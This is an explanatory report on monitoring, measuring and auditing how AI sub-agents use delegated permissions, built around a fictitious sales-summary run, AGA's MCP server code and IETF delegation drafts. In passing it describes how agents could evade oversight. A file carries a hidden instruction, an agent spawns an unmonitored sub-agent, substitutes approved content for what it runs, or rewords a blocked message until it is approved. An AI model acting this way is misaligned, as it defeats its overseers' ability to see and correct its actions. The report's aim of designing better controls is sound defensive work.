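# Measuring how AI sub-agents use delegated permissions

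## Why a permission does not show how it was used

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing and taking steps, whereas a plain chatbot only replies with text. The agent acts through tools, which are ordinary software functions that open a file, query a database, run code or send a message. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, with the tool's name and arguments. The surrounding software executes the request and returns the result to the model, which then picks its next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 works, defines a tool call broadly enough to cover anything that makes a system outside the model read, write, compute, transmit or retrieve information. This includes both looking up a phone number and paying an invoice.

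A sub-agent is an AI agent that carries out part of a task for another agent, called its parent. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each sub-agent in Claude Code, a programming assistant, has its own working memory, tools and permissions, and returns only a summary to its parent. This keeps search results and file contents from cluttering the parent's memory, but it also means the parent receives a conclusion without the steps that led to it.

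A permission covers one thing that an agent may do, such as read a folder or post to a channel. Sub-agents of the same parent can hold different permissions. For example, Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a research sub-agent with read-only access. A delegation is a grant of permissions from a person or agent to another agent, with limits and an expiry time. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, stress that a delegation persists independently of any single run, so one grant can cover retries, parallel calls and further sub-agents. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as splitting a task into pieces. They recommend that an agent delegating a piece of work pass on only the permissions that piece requires.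 *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends the same limit at every step.

### A sales summary

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise fourth-quarter sales, and the agent delegates the job to a sub-agent. The agent gives the sub-agent permission to read the finance folder, search the customer database and post to company chat. It limits the sub-agent to 40 tool calls, 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and 30 minutes. This scenario is adapted from one by Mishra and Sharad, and the figures are fictitious.

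The sub-agent makes 26 calls in 11 minutes and uses 148,000 tokens. Eighteen of the calls read sales files and six search the customer database. One reads a staff pay table, and one posts to a company-wide channel.

This run complied with the delegation. The sub-agent was allowed to read the pay table, which is in the finance folder, and to post in the company-wide channel, which is part of company chat. It used 65 per cent of its allowed calls, 74 per cent of its tokens and a little over a third of its time. Yet most managers would want to ask about two of the 26 calls. A sales summary does not clearly require individual salaries, though sales commissions might explain why the sub-agent read them, and one person's request for a summary does not obviously justify posting to the whole company. In their version of the story, Mishra and Sharad label the customer search "plausible", the reading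 of the pay table an expansion of scope and the post a dissemination.

Like the permission list, the totals do not reveal the two calls. Suppose that in a second run the sub-agent reads a nineteenth sales file instead of the pay table and posts its summary to the sales team's own channel. That run would also have 26 calls (19 reads, 6 searches and 1 post). If the files and messages were of similar length, its token use and duration would be similar too. A manager who saw only the permissions and the totals could not tell the harmless run from the questionable one.

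### Why the permissions are wider than the task

Narrower grants help. The user could have limited access to the eighteen files and the one channel, and Tomašev and colleagues would narrow grants further, to particular rows of a table or a single function of a tool. But permissions usually describe kinds of action. Surapani and colleagues point out that in OAuth, the common standard for giving one program access to another on a user's behalf, a permission such as "read files" does not encode the purpose of the task, the relevant documents or the permitted recipients. An instruction such as "Summarise and send the report" expresses a goal, and the model infers the operations from it. Bucci and Lu make a similar point in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation. A credential can establish that a system may perform a class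 of actions without capturing the conditions and purposes that the person granting the authority had in mind.

The user also cannot always know in advance what the task will need, because an agent works out its approach as it goes. Mishra and Sharad note that the same request can lead to different sequences of tool calls on different runs. For example, the sales figures might refer to a regional file that nobody mentioned. If the agent had access to exactly eighteen files, it would have to stop there until someone extended its access.

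Administrators also have an incentive to grant too much access, and had one long before AI agents. In *Computer Security in the Real World*, Lampson (2004) observed that people notice too little access at once because they can't do their jobs, while too much access goes unnoticed until a security audit or an obvious attack, both of which he said hardly ever happen. An administrator who hears only complaints about tight permissions will loosen them. Administrators of agents will probably do the same, and may loosen permissions even more, because an agent that stalls on a missing permission defeats the purpose of using an agent.

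### Enforcement, monitoring and audit

Organisations control delegated permissions in three ways that are easy to confuse. They can stop an action before it takes effect (enforcement), watch actions as they happen (monitoring), or judge them afterwards from evidence (auditing).

Enforcement needs a component between the agent and the resource that can refuse a request. Lampson calls this component a guard. For agents it is often a gateway, software that receives each tool call and can record or refuse it. In Bucci and Lu's division of the work, someone writes the policy, one component evaluates a proposed action against it, and another blocks the action if it fails. They consider it a common source of failure to assume that a system will always apply the rules written into it, and they want refusal to be the default whenever a check cannot finish. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*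 calls for a check at every privileged action, and *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls for one at every point where an agent retrieves data. A single check at the start of a task cannot detect authority that later becomes outdated. Surapani and colleagues warn that a call that is valid as the first step may be invalid as the fiftieth.

In the sales example, all of this could work perfectly and change nothing. The gateway would allow the agent to read the pay table because it is in the finance folder, and to post to the company-wide channel because it is part of company chat. A more sophisticated rule might bar an agent from wide channels once it has read pay data, and *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* lists the ability to restrict such combinations among its requirements for any adequate design. Surapani and colleagues discuss a very similar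 case, in which an agent reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, and neither step is forbidden on its own. But somebody has to foresee the combination and write the rule, and the review by Surapani and colleagues lists limits on what an agent may combine from separate sources among the field's main unresolved gaps.

Monitoring gives a person or program a second chance to intervene if they see trouble in time. Tomašev and colleagues use the term more broadly, to mean observing, measuring and verifying the state, progress and outcomes of a delegated task, which includes checks after the work is over. Their lightest version checks only the final result, and the sales run does well on that test because the summary arrives early. Their more intensive version tracks intermediate states and resource consumption, and would at least cover the pay table.

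Sub-agents are hard to monitor because they act quickly. The sub-agent in this example makes a call every 25 seconds on average. One person could just about follow one sub-agent at that rate, but not fifty. Bucci and Lu accept that oversight at machine speed cannot consist of reviewing each action, so in practice monitoring relies on alarms for chosen signals. In this example, an alarm set at 80 per cent of any limit would never go off. Monitoring works better when the signal is clear. For example, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a failure in which someone shuts down a parent agent and its sub-agents keep running.

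An audit comes too late to prevent anything, but the auditor has time and can apply a standard that no gateway had, such as whether a sales summary needs a pay table at all. Lampson lists auditing as one of the three basic mechanisms of security, alongside authentication (who made the request?) and authorisation (who may do what?), and describes it as the one that makes it possible to work out later what happened and why. MIT PDOS's lecture notes *Architecting a secure system* justify auditing on the grounds that systems often allow requests by mistake and auditing limits the damage. Mishra and Sharad argue that even where enforcement is correct, an organisation still needs an account of what its agents did with the authority they held. The sales run is an example, because the gateway made no mistake.

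Such an account can be hard to get even when a log exists. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that systems often log an agent's call on a user's behalf just as they would log the user's own action. In the example, the log would show an employee opening a pay table. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for building governance into the design of agent systems, warns that a multi-agent system can keep a correctly formatted audit log that obscures who acted for whom and with what authority. Bucci and Lu therefore ask for records of both each action and the authority behind it.

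It is unclear how common the problem is. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. This is an industry survey, reported here second-hand, and Surapani and colleagues qualify the finding with "if representative".

### Four families of measurement

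The text that delegates permissions to a sub-agent can also require evidence about the sub-agent or how it uses those permissions. Each kind of required evidence is a measurement type, and the types fall into four families.

| Family | Question it answers | In the sales example |
|---|---|---|
| Event records | What did the sub-agent do? | 26 entries, among them the pay table and the company-wide post |
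| Counts | How often? | 26 calls, against a limit of 40 |
| Resource use | How much did it consume? | 148,000 of 200,000 tokens; 11 of 30 minutes |
| State measurements | What was running? | A match or mismatch between the sub-agent's configuration and the approved one |

In computer security, "measurement" on its own often means only the last row. A machine that "measures" its software at start-up computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes, so that someone can compare it with an approved value. This report also uses "measurement" for logs and totals.

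Counts and resource totals are easy to read and useful for detecting excess, such as a sub-agent stuck in a loop that repeats the same search two hundred times. The sales run contains no excess, since each of its two questionable actions happened only once.

A state measurement would most likely also show nothing wrong, since the same program with the same configuration could have produced either the harmless run or the questionable one. That result would still be some evidence that nobody altered the sub-agent's instructions or swapped its code. Surapani and colleagues suggest a related check that would tie each tool to a version and to a hash of its schema, the description the model uses to learn what the tool does. If somebody had rewritten the chat tool's description to encourage posting to everyone, the hash would no longer match, but a record of the call would show an ordinary post.

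The remaining family is event records, which are structured entries that each describe one action, attempted action or authorisation decision. The pay table and the company-wide channel appear by name only in this family. But many event records hold only metadata, such as the tool, the resource and the time, and omit the payload (the arguments and results of the call). From metadata alone, an auditor with all 26 entries would learn that the sub-agent read the pay table and posted to the company-wide channel, but not whether the post contained any salaries.

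Motive is even harder to establish. The same 26 entries could result from a hidden instruction in one of the sales files, the model misreading the task, or a deliberate search for salaries. Mishra and Sharad designed their record format to attribute actions to a delegation, and they chose to leave out intent.

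## How a delegation can specify what must be measured

The records that would show a manager the pay table and the company-wide post exist only if software made them during the run, so the delegation has to list those records in advance.

Attested Governance Artifacts (AGA), a system from a small vendor called Attested Intelligence Holdings, has a field for such a list. AGA is a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. The field is named `measurement_types` and is part of AGA's delegation call. The documentation for version 3.6.6, in Glama's *AGA-mcp-server*, describes AGA as a reference implementation "before independent pilot validation". It is useful as a worked design, but nobody has yet shown independently how well it performs.

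Glama, a directory of MCP servers, reproduces parts of AGA's source code. The tool names in that code match the README for version 2.0.0, Attested Intelligence's *AGA MCP Server*, which cites a white paper from January 2026. The code therefore probably belongs to the version 2 series and dates from 2026. The newer version 3.6.6, whose documentation includes checks dated 28 September 2026, has different tool names and inputs.

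### AGA's signed policy

A delegation in AGA starts from a signed policy for the parent agent. To create the policy, an operator submits the content that AGA will watch, called the subject. In Glama's *aga_create_artifact*, the subject can be any content, such as a program or a configuration file, with optional metadata such as a file name, version and author. The server hashes the content and the metadata separately, or accepts hashes the operator has already computed, and stores the hashes as the approved values.

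The operator can also set how often to measure the subject, when the policy expires, how to respond to a mismatch, and which measurement types apply. The server fills in defaults for anything the operator leaves out. It then signs the policy and loads it into the "portal", the component that makes later comparisons.

The measurement types are hard to identify. The version 2.0.0 README mentions "10 measurement embodiments" without naming them. Only one type, `FILE_SYSTEM_STATE`, appears in the published handlers (the functions that run when an agent calls a tool), where it is used as a fallback label. The input schema accepts any list of text strings, so it would accept a misspelled type or one that the software cannot carry out.

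The same call can take a list of permitted tools, rate limits and forbidden sequences of tools. These go to a separate behaviour monitor, not to the function that builds the signed policy, so the signed policy specifies what to measure and how to respond, but not which tools the agent may use.

### Deriving a policy for a sub-agent

Glama's *aga_delegate_to_subagent* call derives a child policy from the parent's. The handler first looks for a parent policy and stops if it finds none. If the caller names no measurement types or responses, the child gets the parent's. If the caller sets no lifetime, the handler requests 30 minutes.

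Next, the handler calls `deriveArtifact` with the parent policy, the signing key, the purpose of the delegation, and the child's responses, measurement types and requested lifetime. If the derivation succeeds, the handler adds a delegation record to a chain. Each entry in the chain includes a hash of the previous one, so a later change to an entry breaks the link. The record includes hashes of the parent and child policies, the effective lifetime, a description of how the scope shrank, the sub-agent's name, its permitted tools and the purpose.

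That record includes the permitted tools, but they are not among the four items passed to `deriveArtifact`. A comment in the code describes checking the list against the behaviour monitor's baseline, but the line below it only copies the list into a variable. If the agent in the sales example used this call to limit a sub-agent to one file-reading tool, the chain would record the limit, but `deriveArtifact` would build the child policy without it.

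The function also receives nothing that describes the sub-agent, such as its name, code or instructions, so it cannot set an approved hash for a sub-agent that differs from its parent. An operator could register the sub-agent separately, but the new policy would have no link to the parent's. The handler also leaves the parent's policy loaded in the portal, so the next measurement on the same server would use the parent's list of types.

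AGA's documentation gives the rule for deriving a child policy as "Scope can only diminish, never expand." The handler does not enforce this rule itself, so any check must happen inside `deriveArtifact`. Glama does not reproduce that function, so it is unverified whether AGA rejects a child list that goes beyond the parent's. The `scope_diminished` field in the handler's reply does not settle this, because the handler sets it to true whenever the derivation succeeds, even when the child has exactly the parent's types and responses.

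In version 3.6.6, the delegation tool requires the caller to state the measurement types, responses, lifetime and purpose, so a child no longer gets the parent's types by default. Since version 3.5.0, the tool has also refused to delegate after the parent's policy expires. The permitted-tools field is gone, and a policy for AGA's gateway now governs which tools an agent can call. This is clearer than having a field with no effect on the child policy, but it means the delegation call passes on duties and a deadline without any tool permissions.

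### Checking what is running

AGA mainly uses state measurements. In Glama's *aga_measure_subject*, the server hashes the subject's current content and metadata and compares the results with the approved values. If they differ, it applies the first response on the policy's list, such as quarantine. If the list is empty, it only raises an alert. An expired or revoked policy leads to termination. The server then signs a receipt with the current and approved hashes, the outcome and the response, and adds an entry to the chain.

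Suppose someone deletes the line "Post only to the sales team's channel" from the sales sub-agent's approved instructions. The next measurement would reveal a mismatch, but the receipt would not show which line was deleted.

This works only if the server receives the instructions that the sub-agent is using. The handler hashes whatever the caller submits, or accepts a hash that the caller computed beforehand, and does not read the sub-agent's files or memory. A caller with a copy of the approved file could therefore submit the copy while running something else. The equivalent tool in version 3.6.6, `measure_integrity`, also takes the content as an input. To rule out this substitution, an operator would need a separate, trusted program that reads the files in use and submits them.

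The measurement type has no effect on the comparison. `aga_measure_subject` joins all the policy's types into one label on the receipt. Glama's `aga_trigger_measurement` lets the caller name the type, and otherwise uses the first type in the policy, or `FILE_SYSTEM_STATE` if the policy has none. Suppose a policy lists three types, for the instruction file, the list of tools and the program in memory. One call to `aga_measure_subject` would compare one piece of content but produce a receipt that names all three types, which an auditor could easily mistake for proof of three checks.

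According to its description, Glama's *aga_generate_receipt* produces a signed receipt manually, and its inputs include the measurement type and whether there was a mismatch. A caller could apparently use it to get a signed receipt for a measurement that never took place, which makes the label even less reliable. Version 3.6.6 no longer lists this tool, and `measure_integrity` has no input for a type. But that version's delegation call still requires a list of types, so it is unclear how the list affects the measurement.

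AGA checks tool use separately. Glama's *aga_measure_behavior* records the names of the tools an agent has called and checks for violations of the behaviour monitor's baseline. In version 3.6.6, these violations include unauthorised tools, excessive rates and forbidden sequences. The monitor only reports them unless the caller requests action. This check is closer to measuring how an agent uses its permissions, but the `measurement_types` field does not control it. In the published code, a delegation that lists measurement types gets state measurements with different labels.

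The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, is working on attestation, in which a device or program supplies signed evidence about its own state. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Measured Component* (Frost, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines a measured component as an object in the environment under examination whose state a program can sample and typically hash. Examples include firmware in flash memory, software loaded at start-up, data in a file system and values in a processor's registers. Each component needs a name and a raw or hashed value, and a hashed value also needs the name of the hash algorithm. A version number and the identities of the component's signers are optional.

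Under this standard, an instruction file, a tool list and a program in memory would be separate components, each with its own value. A verifier that expected all three would detect a missing one. The standard also separates the signature of whoever approved a component from the signature on the evidence. This matters for sub-agents because the server that measured a tool may not belong to the company that wrote it.

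A measured component covers only state, so the 26 tool calls in the sales example would need a different format. An operator also cannot hash all of an agent's state if the agent uses a language model that runs on another company's servers, as many do. The operator can still hash its own instructions, code and tool descriptions, and record the name of the model that the provider claims to be running.

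### Which measurements a sub-agent should inherit

The rule that scope can only diminish makes sense for permissions, because a chain of delegations cannot create new authority if no sub-agent can do more than its parent. But AGA's delegation call uses "scope" for a request made up of measurement types, responses and a lifetime. A shorter lifetime restricts the sub-agent, while a shorter list of measurements or responses gives it more freedom.

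Suppose a parent's policy lists the responses "quarantine" and "alert only", in that order, and the child's policy lists "alert only". The child's list is a subset of the parent's, but AGA applies the first response on the list, so a mismatch that would quarantine the parent would only raise an alert about the child. A plain subset test has the same problem with measurement types. If `deriveArtifact` uses one, it will accept a child that has all of its parent's access but almost none of its parent's measurements.

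This gives an agent a way around its own supervision. Suppose the user requires an event record for every file the sales agent reads, and a hidden instruction in one file persuades the agent to look up salaries in the pay table. The agent could create a sub-agent with access to the same folder and no duty to record reads. Neither agent would exceed its permissions, and no event record would mention the pay table. Records could also go missing innocently, if a model chose a short list of measurements to make the task faster.

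A better rule treats permissions and measurements differently. The child's permissions must be a subset of the parent's, and for each permission the child keeps, its measurements must include all of the parent's. In symbols, let P(d) be the set of permissions in a delegation d, and let M(d, p) be the set of measurements that d requires for permission p. If c is a child of d, then:

- P(c) ⊆ P(d), and
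- M(d, p) ⊆ M(c, p) for every p in P(c).

If the second condition holds at each step in a chain of n delegations, then M(d₀, p) ⊆ M(d₁, p) ⊆ … ⊆ M(dₙ, p) for any permission p that is passed all the way down. The last sub-agent is therefore watched at least as closely as the first agent in everything it can do.

Tying measurements to permissions also avoids some pointless work. Suppose the user requires event records for all reading, searching and posting, plus a copy of every chat message. A sub-agent that can only read the finance folder must still produce event records of its reads, but it doesn't have to copy chat messages because it can't send any. A rule that made each sub-agent keep all of its parent's measurement requirements would not allow this.

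The rule needs some refinement before a program could apply it, because delegations often narrow a permission instead of passing it on unchanged, for example from the finance folder to one subfolder. The narrower permission should inherit the measurements of the broader one. If it falls under two of the parent's permissions, it should inherit the measurements of both. Otherwise an agent could claim that its access came from whichever permission had fewer measurements.

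Some measurements, such as a token total or a hash of the sub-agent's instructions, apply to the whole delegation rather than to any single permission. A sub-agent should therefore inherit the duty to make these measurements as long as it has any permissions. The approved hash will usually have to change, because a sub-agent normally has different instructions from its parent.

"Includes all of the parent's" should mean that the child is measured at least as often as the parent, in at least as much detail and with at least as strong a response. The version 2.0.0 README gives a range of 10 milliseconds to an hour for the time between AGA's measurements. A child with the same types of measurement as its parent, but checked only hourly, could do a great deal between measurements.

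*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, comes close to this rule. It gives each delegation a scope, an expiry time and a "floor". The scope is a set of permissions that can only shrink, and the floor is a set of conditions that can only tighten. For example, one condition sets a budget for writes along the whole chain, which a child can lower but not raise. A child cannot remove a condition by omitting it. A verifier must check every link in the chain and reject the whole chain if any link breaks a rule.

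None of the conditions in Hassan's draft is about measurement, and the draft has no direct way to require a set that can only grow, since a child's set must be a subset of its parent's. But the draft also allows conditions with a minimum value, which could be used instead. Records of file reads could have level 0 for none, level 1 for metadata and level 2 for the full payload. A child of a parent at level 1 could then choose level 1 or 2. Each type of measurement would need its own condition, which would apply to the whole delegation instead of to each permission.

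### When a sub-agent should be exempt

The most obvious drawback of a strict rule is that measurement duties accumulate. Each agent in a chain can add duties and none can remove them, so the sub-agents at the bottom end up with the most, even though they often do the simplest and most repetitive work. A sub-agent that checks whether each of ten thousand files exists may not need the same records as an agent that can edit them.

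Privacy is a stronger reason for exceptions. Suppose a sales agent asks a payroll sub-agent for total commissions. The payroll sub-agent can read individual salaries, but the sales agent should see only the total. If the sales agent's delegation requires a full copy of every result, and the sales agent can read those copies, the measurement gives it the salaries that the division of work was meant to keep from it. State measurements can also reveal too much. Frost and colleagues warn that component names and versions could give an attacker detailed information about the software on a device, and that stable names may allow tracking.

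Other measurements don't apply to the sub-agent. For example, a delegation might require a hash of a program file when the sub-agent is a service that another company runs. Then either the delegation fails or someone enters a meaningless value to get it through. The second is worse because an auditor may take the value seriously.

These are reasons to allow exceptions, but the delegating agent should not be able to approve its own. Otherwise the rule would not stop the agent in the earlier example from hiding its search for salaries. Under Hassan's draft, anyone who wants a grant to have wider scope or weaker conditions must make a separate, explicit request, visible to whoever gives consent, and the result is a new delegation that starts its own chain. The same procedure would suit measurements, although it would be slow if a person had to review every harmless exception.

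The person who sets the measurements could save time by stating the permitted exceptions in the original grant. An exception could replace a measurement with a less revealing one instead of removing it. For example, the payroll sub-agent could keep a hash of each result instead of a copy, so that an auditor with lawful access to the original could later check it against the hash. Another possible substitute comes from Hassan's draft, which requires a trusted party to evaluate conditions on private data and release only a signed yes or no. In the payroll case, such a party could confirm that a result contained no individual salaries without showing the result to the sales agent.

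*Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), a comparison of delegation formats for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, describes a gentler approach for rules about further delegation. A grant can contain a request, labelled "Please", that the recipient may decline without being refused access. Ideally, the recipient has somewhere to record why it declined. Such a request would suit measurements that are useful but not essential, but it would be a poor choice for anything an auditor has to rely on, since an agent with something to hide could decline and write down a plausible reason.

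Zagidulin and Caballero also explain why some delegation formats don't ban further delegation. An agent can always pass on requests for another agent or share its key, so a ban only hides the delegation. Heavy measurement duties could have a similar effect, because a parent might make calls on a helper's behalf to avoid creating a formal delegation with long requirements. The parent's own measurements would still cover these calls, but the records wouldn't show that a second agent was involved.

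### Tokens and agreements that could carry the list

AGA puts its list of measurements in its own policy format. Many organisations already delegate authority with access tokens, so a list sent with the token would be easier to adopt. Zagidulin and Caballero found that the formats they compared tend to share the same fields: the agent, the person or organisation it acts for, the resource, the permitted actions, any extra conditions and the chain of earlier delegations. None of these common fields is for measurements, so the field for extra conditions is the closest fit.

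In OAuth token exchange, an agent that wants to delegate obtains a token for the next agent from a central authorisation server, which can record every delegation it handles. The server would be a natural place to apply the inheritance rule, because it could compare the parent's measurements with the child's and refuse to issue a token if any were missing. But each new delegation depends on reaching the server, which can be awkward when sub-agents are short-lived or belong to different organisations.

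An ordinary OAuth permission is a short string, too small to hold much of a list of duties. An extension called rich authorization requests lets a token carry structured details of what it authorises. IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), another draft, uses this structure for chains of agents and requires each child's authority to be a subset of its parent's. The same structure could hold a list of measurements, but software would have to check that each child's list includes everything in its parent's. A developer who put measurements among the permissions would reproduce the problem in AGA's rule.

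Capability tokens, which name a resource and the actions allowed on it, work without a central server. In formats such as zCaps and UCAN, a token's holder can sign a narrower version for another agent. IETF's *Attenuating Agent Tokens* (2026) brings this approach to OAuth-based agents, with a component near the resource that verifies the whole chain of delegations offline. Each holder can add restrictions but not remove them, so if the first token is valid only through a gateway that records calls, every token derived from it is too.

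That protection fails if a gateway ignores restrictions it does not understand. Hassan's draft requires verifiers to reject any unknown condition, and they would need to do the same with any measurement duty they do not understand. Because delegation can happen offline, a new sub-agent may also be unknown to every server until it tries to use its token. Hassan points out that the parent's token remains valid after the parent has made a narrower one. A sub-agent that obtained its parent's token and could use it would escape any measurements the parent had added for the child.

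Measurement duties may be safer in a document that the delegating agent cannot edit. *Delegation Grant Profile v0.1*, from a small project, separates a mission policy signed by its issuer, the grant that gives an agent its authority, and a signed receipt for each step in the chain. If the mission policy listed the required measurements, agents further down the chain could write new grants without changing those requirements.

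Tomašev and colleagues propose in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that the two parties instead agree on the terms of monitoring when they delegate. An agreement can cover details that are hard to fit in a token, such as how often a sub-agent reports, who can read its records and how long they are kept. This is particularly useful when the sub-agent belongs to another company with its own confidentiality duties. But a database that receives a tool call normally gets the token without the agreement. One solution would be to put a hash of the agreement in the token, so that a gateway or auditor could check which terms applied.

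An authorization token or an agreement can create a duty to measure usage, but some component still has to record it. A gateway is well placed to record tool calls, while the number of tokens the model used has to come from whatever runs the model. A usable delegation should therefore name the source of each measurement.

### The sales delegation written out

The structure below is one way to write the delegation in the sales example. The format and values are fictitious. The user requires event records for all three permissions, and the agent also requires a copy of each chat message when it delegates to the sub-agent. An auditor could use that copy to check whether the company-wide post contained any salaries.

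```
{
  "delegation": "sales-q4-summary",
  "parent": "sales-q4",              // the user's grant to the agent
  "sub_agent": "sales-summariser",
  "expires_after_minutes": 30,
  "limits": { "tool_calls": 40, "tokens": 200000 },

  "permissions": [
    { "allow": "read finance folder",
      "measure": ["event record"] }, // names each file, omits its contents
    { "allow": "search customer database",
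      "measure": ["event record"] },
    { "allow": "post to company chat",
      "measure": ["event record",
                  "message copy"] }  // the agent's addition
  ],

  "measure_whole_delegation": [      // duties not tied to one permission
    "tool-call count", "token total", "running time",
    "hash of instructions and tool list"
  ],
  "approved_hash": "9f2c...",        // this sub-agent's, not its parent's
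  "on_mismatch": "stop and alert the user",

  "sources": {
    "gateway": ["event record", "message copy", "tool-call count"],
    "agent runtime": ["token total", "running time"],
    "separate checker": ["hash of instructions and tool list"]
  },

  "exceptions": [                    // only the user can add to this list
    { "replace": "message copy",
      "with": "message hash",
      "when": "posting to the HR team's private channel" }
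  ],

  "further_delegation": {
    "permissions": "same or fewer",
    "measurements": "same or more for each permission kept"
  }
}
```

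## Records of individual tool calls

The sales delegation requires an event record for every read, search and post. A record with only a tool name and a time would technically meet that requirement, but an auditor could not tell from it which file the sub-agent had read.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain that a log can fall short in coverage or fidelity. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity is the share of required fields preserved for each recorded action. A log that lists every database call but omits the queries and results has high coverage but low fidelity.

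Missing fields can be a bigger problem than missing entries. Nian and colleagues consider rules that a program can check against a log, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". The check has three possible results: the run complied, the run broke the rule, or the log is inconclusive. If a rule needs a field that is missing from every step whose record could supply it, the log is inconclusive. A log format with no field for approvals therefore can't be used to check a rule about approvals, however many entries the log has. Nian and colleagues admit that this result is not deep, but it means that an organisation should decide what it wants to check before it chooses a log format.

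### The eight fields of the Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that records each agent action in eight fields. The questions in the last column apply these fields to the sales example.

| Field | Contents | What an auditor could not answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | Did the model ask for the pay table, or did other software change the request? |
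| Policy evaluation | The rules that applied, their verdicts and the policy version | Which rule let the sub-agent read the pay table? |
| Human approval | Who approved the action, when, and the prompt they saw | Did anyone agree to the company-wide post, and did they know which channel it would go to? |
| Execution | The command or call that went to the tool, with exact parameters | What did the tool receive? |
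| Effects | The returned data, change of state, outside response or error | Did the message appear in the channel? |
| Context provenance | The sources and earlier tool outputs that the agent had used, and whether it was working in a test or live environment | Which file might have prompted the sub-agent to look up salaries? |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's program, tools and add-on packages | Was this the approved version of the chat tool? |
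| Delegation provenance | The requesting agent, the event behind its request and the authority it passed on | For whom did the sub-agent read the pay table? |

The recorder stores the time, a sequence number and an event ID alongside these fields. Other agent logs often lack such basic details. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing agent logs through a rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never timestamps. The checker's general rules wrongly flagged 29.3 per cent of harmless runs.

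An approval field that holds only a name is weak evidence, since anyone who can write to the log could enter one. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action. The prompt shown to the approver is also worth keeping, because a manager who clicked "yes" to "Post the summary?" agreed to less than one who saw the message and the channel name.

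Context provenance is probably the hardest field to fill in, because it requires following information through the agent's working memory as well as its tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia built software that does this and tested it on 120 runs with planted faults. With complete records, tracing backwards from the failure found the exact step that caused it in 98.3 per cent of runs. When they removed the links between inputs and outputs, the success rate fell to 48.3 per cent. They chose faults that arise when information moves between an agent's stores, so these links would probably help less with other kinds of error.

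Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted an attack in a synthetic log and searched for the policy check on the harmful action. A text search of plain logs returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. The comparison favors their design, because they wrote the queries themselves and used plain text logs as the baseline instead of an established audit product.

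### Proposed, allowed, executed and changed

Many logs compress a call into one line, such as "post_message: OK". That line could mean that the model proposed the call, that a policy allowed it, that the tool ran it, or that something changed as a result. The company-wide post could have stopped at any of these points:

| What happened | Proposed | Allowed | Executed | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
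| The gateway refused the post | Yes | No | No | No |
| The gateway allowed it, but the chat tool had crashed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The chat tool ran, but the channel rejected the message as too long | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The message appeared in the channel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AGA's gateway would produce the same PERMITTED receipt in the last three cases, because it signs the receipt before it forwards the call. According to its documentation, reproduced by Glama, such a receipt "records a policy decision, not confirmed execution".

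When AGA runs the tool as a local process, signing the record first prevents any call it cannot record from reaching the tool. A gateway that signed afterwards could crash between the call and the record, leaving no evidence of a call that had, for example, messaged the whole company. The safest design is to write one entry before the call and another after it, with a shared call ID. An auditor could then identify calls with an unknown outcome by finding first entries that have no second.

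The outcome of a tool call is sometimes unknown. In a test of AGA version 3.6.2, the gateway dropped a tool's result because, at 9 million characters, it was too long. The agent got a timeout error after 30 seconds, although the tool had run. In another test, the gateway spent 43.8 seconds exporting 4,000 receipts and handled nothing else during that time, so a call that the tool had answered in two seconds also timed out. Version 3.6.6 exports receipts more efficiently.

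An agent that gets a timeout error may reasonably try again. Repeating a file read does little harm, but repeating a call that posts a message may show the whole company the same message twice. The log would contain two PERMITTED receipts whether the channel received zero, one or two messages.

The proposed call can also differ from the executed one. AGA 3.6.2 sometimes corrupted accented letters when their bytes arrived in two parts, and in those cases its receipt contained a hash of the corrupted arguments. Suppose the sales sub-agent searched for a customer called José and the database received a garbled name. An auditor who saw only the executed call might blame the model for the failed search.

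Effects are less obvious for reads than for posts. Reading the pay table doesn't change it, but the sub-agent now has salaries in its working memory and could include them in anything it writes later, so Bindschaedler and colleagues count returned data as an effect. They also want the effect field to hold the observable outcome instead of the agent's interpretation, so a sub-agent's report that it "posted the summary successfully" would not qualify. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness (the ordinary code between calls to the model) write every record, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

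### Refused and failed attempts

Although a refused call changes nothing, leaving it out of the record can hide how an agent got a later call approved. Nian and colleagues give an example in which an agent queries customer records and tries to send an email, but a policy check blocks the email. The agent changes the content, tries again and gets a person's approval. A log of completed actions would show only the query and the approved email, so an auditor could not tell whether the agent had done its job or had reworded a forbidden message until it got through.

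The sales run could hide something similar. Suppose that before it opened the pay table, the sub-agent had tried to open three files in the personnel folder, and the gateway had refused each time. The 26 completed calls would be the same, but opening the pay table would look like a fourth attempt to find personal data rather than something that happened while the sub-agent was looking for commissions. The refusals still would not prove a motive, since a model that had misread its task could make the same attempts.

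Another reason to record failed calls is that they can still have effects. A tool that updates 500 customer entries might stop with an error after 300. A log that omitted the failed call would leave those 300 changes unexplained.

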